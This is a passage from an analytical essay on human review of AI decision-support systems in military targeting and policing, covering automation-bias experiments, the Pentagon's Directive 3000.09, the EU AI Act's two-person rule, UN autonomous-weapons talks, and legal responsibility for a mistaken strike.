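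Explanations tend to make people accept more advice, which helps only if the advice is right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations increased acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations. In the Israeli study, the extra detail made participants more willing to approve strikes that the software recommended. According to the abstract, it also led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. An explanation is most likely to help if it gives reviewers something to check, such as the date of a photograph or the source of an address.

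General warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced the bias that non-experts picked up from an AI in a simulated medical task. The Australian trainees were also warned, and they ignored even the correct labels. Participants in the missile experiments, however, often followed a robot that had said it could make mistakes. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt the whole system but does not help them find specific errors.

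Adding a second person works best if the judgments are independent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which one person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. If people are right with probability H and the AI with probability A, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability HA + H²(1 − A) + HA(1 − H). When both H and A are 80 per cent, this gives about 90 per cent. With the accuracy rates from the face matching experiment, it gives about 84 per cent, which is better than the 79 per cent people achieved when the system advised them, but worse than the system alone.

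An army that worries more about false targets could require both reviewers to approve each name. If each reviewer independently catches half of the errors and rejects a tenth of the correct names, 25 of the 100 errors remain and the army loses 171 of the 900 correct names. The second reviewer helps much less if both read the same file or if the second can see the first one's signature. Agreement between machines can mislead people in the same way. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering experiment, teams usually abandoned less than 2 per cent of their correct answers for wrong AI advice. The rate rose above 10 per cent when several AIs gave the same wrong answer.

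Agencies can measure reviewers' performance by planting errors among real cases, much as airports show fake weapons to X-ray screeners. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of 50 per cent, an agency could estimate the true rate to within about ten percentage points. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The agency would have to ensure that a planted name never reached a pilot or an arrest team.

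### From the laboratory to combat and arrests

The face matching results probably apply quite well to an officer who compares a stranger with a photograph on a phone. They apply less well to the review of a military target file, which may not contain the information needed to catch the error, as with the school in Minab.

Errors are also rarer in real targeting than in most experiments, and the work lasts much longer. The West Point cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and half of the advice they received was wrong. The American campaign against Iran lasted more than five weeks, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Reviewers who see hundreds of mostly correct targets a day may grow careless in a way that a short test cannot reveal. Real stakes could make them more careful, as the Israeli results suggest, but orders,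 quotas and anger at an enemy could make them less careful, as could a rule like the Home Office's, which requires officials to explain only their rejections.

Most of these experiments also tested only how people responded to a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. Some staff who trusted Maven before the Minab strike reportedly made this kind of error. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem in which software narrows a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice. A reviewer who only approves or rejects what is on the screen cannot restore the options the software left out.

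People can also do great harm by rejecting a correct output. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Training reviewers only to distrust machines could make such mistakes more likely.

Agencies that make arrests could collect the missing data fairly easily. For each lead, they could record the officer's own judgment, the system's answer, the evidence the officer consulted and the time spent. Fingerprints or documents would later establish who the person was. Agencies would also have to follow up a sample of rejected leads to learn how many were correct.

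Armies rarely get such a clear answer, because a strike can destroy the evidence. A separate team could take a random sample of the system's recommendations before anyone reviews them, and check each one against sources that the reviewers do not use. If 10 per cent were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about 30 errors, and the army could count how many the ordinary reviewers caught. It could also test reviewers on old cases with known answers, including the Minab school, using the same screens and time limits as in war.

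## Rules on human review and legal responsibility

Experiments can show what helps reviewers catch a machine's errors, but armies and police forces may ignore the findings unless a rule obliges them to apply them. The law of war requires attackers to verify targets as far as feasible, but it does not specify how long they must spend or what evidence they must consult. Governments have drawn up more detailed rules for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves, and the European Union has adopted one for face recognition. Neither the weapons rules nor the EU rule covers systems such as Lavender and Maven, because a person formally makes the decision and an army uses them.

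### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It bans no type of weapon and does not define "appropriate". American officials have told other governments that the word is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the mission.

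How strictly the Pentagon reviews a weapon depends mainly on whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, point out and rank possible targets. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before the military develops them, and again before it fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval, and neither do some supervised systems that defend ships and bases. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review to meet an urgent military need.

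The directive largely does not apply to decision-support systems, because they are not weapons. Suppose Maven recommends a building as a target, an officer approves it and a Tomahawk flies to the coordinates. Under the directive's definitions, the officer selected the target, even if the decision took only a few seconds. The military has to show that a weapon's design allows for human judgment, but nobody has to record how much judgment the officer used.

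Congress has added reporting requirements but has not set a stricter standard. The annual defence act of December 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive. The next year's act requires regular reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither requirement covers how officers check Maven's recommendations.

The Pentagon's strategy favours faster adoption of AI, and Toh and Ayoub report that it wants to become an "AI-first" force. Because the Pentagon also rejects suppliers' limits on lawful uses, its own policy matters more. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that OpenAI's contract says its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That promise is weaker than it looks because the Pentagon's directive generally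 requires human judgment, not human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

### Two people for a biometric match

The European Union's AI Act has a more concrete rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by their faces or other physical features, usually from a distance and without their active involvement. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the act's preamble, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks.

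The rule is stricter than the American directive because it specifies the number of reviewers and requires each to verify the match. But a second reviewer may do little to reduce the share of confirmed matches that are wrong. Suppose two officers reviewed 1,000 matches, 100 of them wrong, and performed as badly as the participants in Hua and colleagues' face matching experiment, with independent errors. About 56 wrong matches and 620 correct ones would pass both checks, so about 8 per cent of the confirmed matches would be wrong, compared with 9 per cent after one review. A second officer would help more by checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time.

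The exceptions cover many of the most likely users. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement in Article 14(5) of the AI Act for police, migration, border control and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Phone tracking and number-plate readers fall outside Article 14(5) because they do not identify anyone by physical features.

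The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

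Its definition leaves out most decision-support systems. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Lavender and Maven have no weapons of their own, but if an army connected Lavender to armed drones that attacked the listed men without further approval, the combination would fit the definition. It would not fit if the drones could fire only after an officer approved each name, even if each approval took only 20 seconds.

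Before the group adopted its report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the final definition depends on a system's capability, not the purpose for which it was designed, according to a United Nations transcript. He also distinguished between a system that picks what to attack from within a category of targets, which remains within the definition, and an attack on a specific group that the attackers "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. It is unclear how this distinction would apply to officers who adopt a software-generated list without examining the names, because they have formally determined the group but the software chose its members.

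Delegates also disagreed over the term "human control". Varella reports that in March the United States rejected it and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In September Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged governments to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Delegates' later statements suggest that the final wording is "control and human judgment". Under that wording, a government could argue that a technical limit, such as software that confines a weapon to an area, counts as control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase does not require constant, direct human control.

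Under the 2025 draft, states were also to restrict a weapon's types of target, area, duration and number of attacks, ensure they could deactivate it, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Some of this detail was later removed. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from the day before the group adopted its report. France listed several missing subjects, including how to put accountability into practice.

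In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already identified two serious gaps in the draft. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and radars. As an example of an object that is not military by nature, it gave a civilian bus that had carried soldiers and then returned to ordinary service. A family house is similar, since it can become a military objective only through its use, purpose or location. The restriction would therefore stop an autonomous weapon from choosing a house as a target, but it would not apply to an officer who approved a house as a target after software had proposed it.

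A week after the group finished, governments met and set out their aims for the next stage. The meeting is transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table combines the governments' statements from that meeting with their positions at the review conference in November.

| Government | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Praised the September report, wanted several more years of expert work and preferred voluntary norms to a treaty |
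| Russia | Existing law is sufficient, and each state should decide how to exercise human control |
| China | Supports developing rules under a mandate that everyone can accept |
| India | Wants to continue discussions without stigmatising new technology |
| Türkiye | Opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty |
| United Kingdom | Wants a new mandate that builds on the report and keeps broad support |
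| France | Could accept treaty negotiations, but would compromise to keep consensus |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Want a binding protocol |

The conference ended on 21 November without authorising treaty negotiations. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and postponed the decision on whether the text would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers. The conference's Swiss president called it a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

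The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule that majority could not force a decision. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* names India and Israel among the states that have persistently blocked progress. It also notes that supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines wrote their own treaty outside the convention. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, but it would not bind states that refused to join.

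The UN discusses decision-support systems separately, and those talks are less advanced. A three-day consultation in 2026 on military uses of AI covered these systems, and speakers discussed Maven's use in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The United States did not attend.

### The September 2026 hearing in Congress

All these weapons rules distinguish cases by whether a person makes the decision. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

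The arithmetic supports the witnesses if an army uses its software at full capacity. Checking each of Maven's reported 5,000 targets a day for 15 minutes would take about 104 people working 12-hour shifts. Ten people could spend only about a minute and a half on each target, though a named officer would still have approved every one.

Software that prepares a file in minutes can leave more time for verification, so speed does not have to reduce control. That benefit disappears if commanders use the saved time to attack more targets. Toh and Ayoub add that some systems are proprietary, so the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor how well they perform.

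Human approval still has a legal purpose because it identifies a person who made the decision. To have control, reviewers also need the time, evidence and authority to reject a target. A useful rule for decision-support systems could require the army to log the evidence each reviewer consulted and to limit targets to the number its staff can verify.

### A strike on the wrong house

In a hypothetical strike, a decision-support system correctly identifies a man as a fighter and links his phone to a house. The system proposes a house as a target whenever its confidence in such a link passes a threshold the commander chose. But the fighter gave the phone to a cousin a month ago. An operator reads the file, the commander approves the attack, and a bomb kills the cousin and four relatives while the fighter is on the other side of town.

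The state is the easiest to hold responsible in principle, because nobody has to prove that a particular soldier committed a crime. The family would still need to show that the strike broke the law. The duty to take precautions requires the state to make an effort, but not to guarantee the result. If analysts watched the house, compared the caller's voice with a recording of the fighter and reasonably concluded that he was there, the strike may have been lawful, in which case the state would owe nothing under the law of war. If they had a recording and enough time but did not compare the voices, the state probably broke its duty and owes reparation.

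That reparation is hard to collect. International courts mostly hear claims between states that have accepted their authority. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm in a war that had ended almost two decades earlier. The court left the Congolese government to distribute the money to victims. The family could sue in the attacker's own courts, but American courts have dismissed such claims without deciding whether the strike was lawful.

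### Why an honest mistake is rarely a war crime

A war crime requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, called the mental element. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The operator in the example meant to attack a fighter. Under the statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind, so an honest belief that the fighter was in the house would normally defeat this charge. The belief does not have to be reasonable, but judges are less likely to accept that an absurd belief was honest.

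An operator who only suspects that the phone has changed hands is harder to classify. At the ICC, a person has knowledge of a result if they are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which judges have read as virtual certainty. An operator who puts the chance at one in three has taken a serious risk but probably does not meet that standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal's recklessness standard would have made the same operator easier to convict.

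A wrong location is not a defence to every charge. It is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. If the operator knew that ten children were asleep in the house and that the fighter was a low-ranking guard, prosecutors could bring that charge even though the guard was absent. They would judge the attack by what the operator knew and expected when it began.

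Simple carelessness falls below both standards. An operator who forgot to check the age of the phone record may face discipline or a charge of dereliction of duty under the army's own law, but usually not a war crimes trial. This limit is justified because soldiers have to act on incomplete information, and a law that treated every mistake as a war crime would punish people who had done their best. Its drawback is that an army can give reviewers so little information that any mistakes they make are honest ones, and therefore not war crimes.

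### Command responsibility

Commanders are criminally responsible if they order a crime. They can also be responsible for crimes that they did not order, under a rule called command responsibility. The ICC's version requires prosecutors to prove that:

- the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime;
- the commander knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known;
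- the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them;
- the crimes resulted from a failure to control those forces properly.

The "should have known" standard for commanders is lower than the standard for the operator, and it covers some forms of negligence. But it applies only if someone else committed a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake about the house, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The computer cannot count as the subordinate who committed the crime, because the law treats it as equipment. Even when there is an underlying crime, these cases are difficult. The ICC's first conviction on this basis, of the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016, was overturned on appeal.

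The results for the house therefore depend heavily on what people knew:

| | Honest mistake after every feasible check | Nobody made an obvious check | The operator was sure that only civilians were there |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Probably no breach | Owes reparation | Owes reparation |
| Operator | Not liable | Discipline, or a charge under military law | War crime |
| Commander | Not liable | Discipline, especially if the commander told staff to skip the check | Liable for ordering the crime, or for culpably failing to prevent or punish it |
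| Developer | Not liable | Perhaps liable to the army under the contract if a known fault contributed | Usually not liable without having meant to help |

The developer's position changes if it hid something. If its tests showed that one link in 10 was wrong but it told the army one in 100, the commander could reasonably argue that the company had misled them about the risk. The army might sue, but the family would face the obstacles that protect suppliers from claims by outsiders.

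### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that automation will cause wrongful deaths for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. They reason that people are responsible only for outcomes they could foresee and control. A learning system can behave in ways that its programmers did not intend and its commander cannot predict, and a machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use weapons for which nobody could be held responsible.

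In the example, suppose the software had learned that a phone seldom changes owners when it moves to a new home. That might be true in peacetime but not in a war. The programmer did not write the rule, the commander did not know about it, and the operator saw only a high score, so each of them can honestly say that they did not expect this mistake.

The opposing view is that people can be responsible for a system's mistake without having foreseen that particular mistake. Someone chose to use the system, decided how much checking it needed and set the threshold. On this view, a commander who knows that some of the system's answers will be wrong is responsible for those choices, much as a commander who fires inaccurate artillery is responsible for where the shells may land.

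Suppose a threshold of 90 puts 500 houses on the list, 20 of them wrongly, and a threshold of 80 puts 1,000 on it, 100 of them wrongly. Lowering the threshold raises the overall error rate from 4 to 10 per cent, but 80 of the 500 added houses are wrong, an error rate of 16 per cent. A commander who lowers it accepts those 80 wrong houses in exchange for 420 more correct ones. If the cousin's house had a score of 84, it was on the list only because the commander lowered the threshold.

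This is a strong answer to the claim that nobody is morally responsible, but it works less well in criminal law. The commander knows that about 100 of the 1,000 houses on the list are wrongly identified, but believes that each one is probably correct. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was virtually certain to kill civilians in at least one of the houses. A defence lawyer would reply that every commander in a long war knows some attacks will go wrong, and that knowing this is different from intending to attack a civilian home. The defence would probably succeed at the ICC if the army made serious checks on each house. If it made none, the known error rate would be good evidence of recklessness and of a failure to take feasible precautions.

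The argument also assumes that the commander understands the threshold. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, recommends better technical training for commanders and enough time to verify the targets that software generates. An engineer may set the default, a data officer may know the error rate, and the officer who approves the strike may see neither. The 2025 UN draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", which rules out blaming the software but does not settle which person is responsible. An army could largely resolve this by requiring a named commander to sign off on the threshold, its measured error rate, and the checks that must follow.

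### State liability without criminal fault

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes a different remedy, called "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation even if no one is convicted of a crime. In 2016 she argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted with criminal intent. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

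Under the later version, the cousin's surviving relatives would receive compensation in every column of the table. They would have to show that the state's attack killed civilians, but not what the operator believed, how the software worked or whether the commander chose a reasonable threshold. This would help most when the evidence is secret. The rule would cover both decision support and autonomous weapons, so an army could not avoid it by adding a 20-second human approval.

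Liability could also give the state a reason to check more carefully. If compensation for a wrongly bombed house averages $500,000, a $1,000 voice comparison that reduces the chance of bombing the wrong house from 10 to 4 per cent would reduce average compensation by $30,000 per strike. The duty to take precautions already requires such a check if it is feasible, but outsiders can seldom prove that the army skipped it. With liability for every wrong house, the state would owe compensation even without that proof.

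Critics can object that a rich state might treat compensation as the price of bombing doubtful targets, so the payments would have to be large. They also could not replace criminal trials for people who knew what they were doing. Automatic liability would give armies a reason to deny that a strike was theirs or insist that the dead were fighters. Relatives would no longer have to prove fault, but they would still need access to records or an independent investigator to show who carried out the strike and that the dead were civilians.

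Space law, a less contentious field, provides a precedent. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. Governments accepted that rule for rare accidents but are much less likely to accept it for war, in which a single campaign can hit 13,000 targets. The United States and Russia have so far refused even to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.
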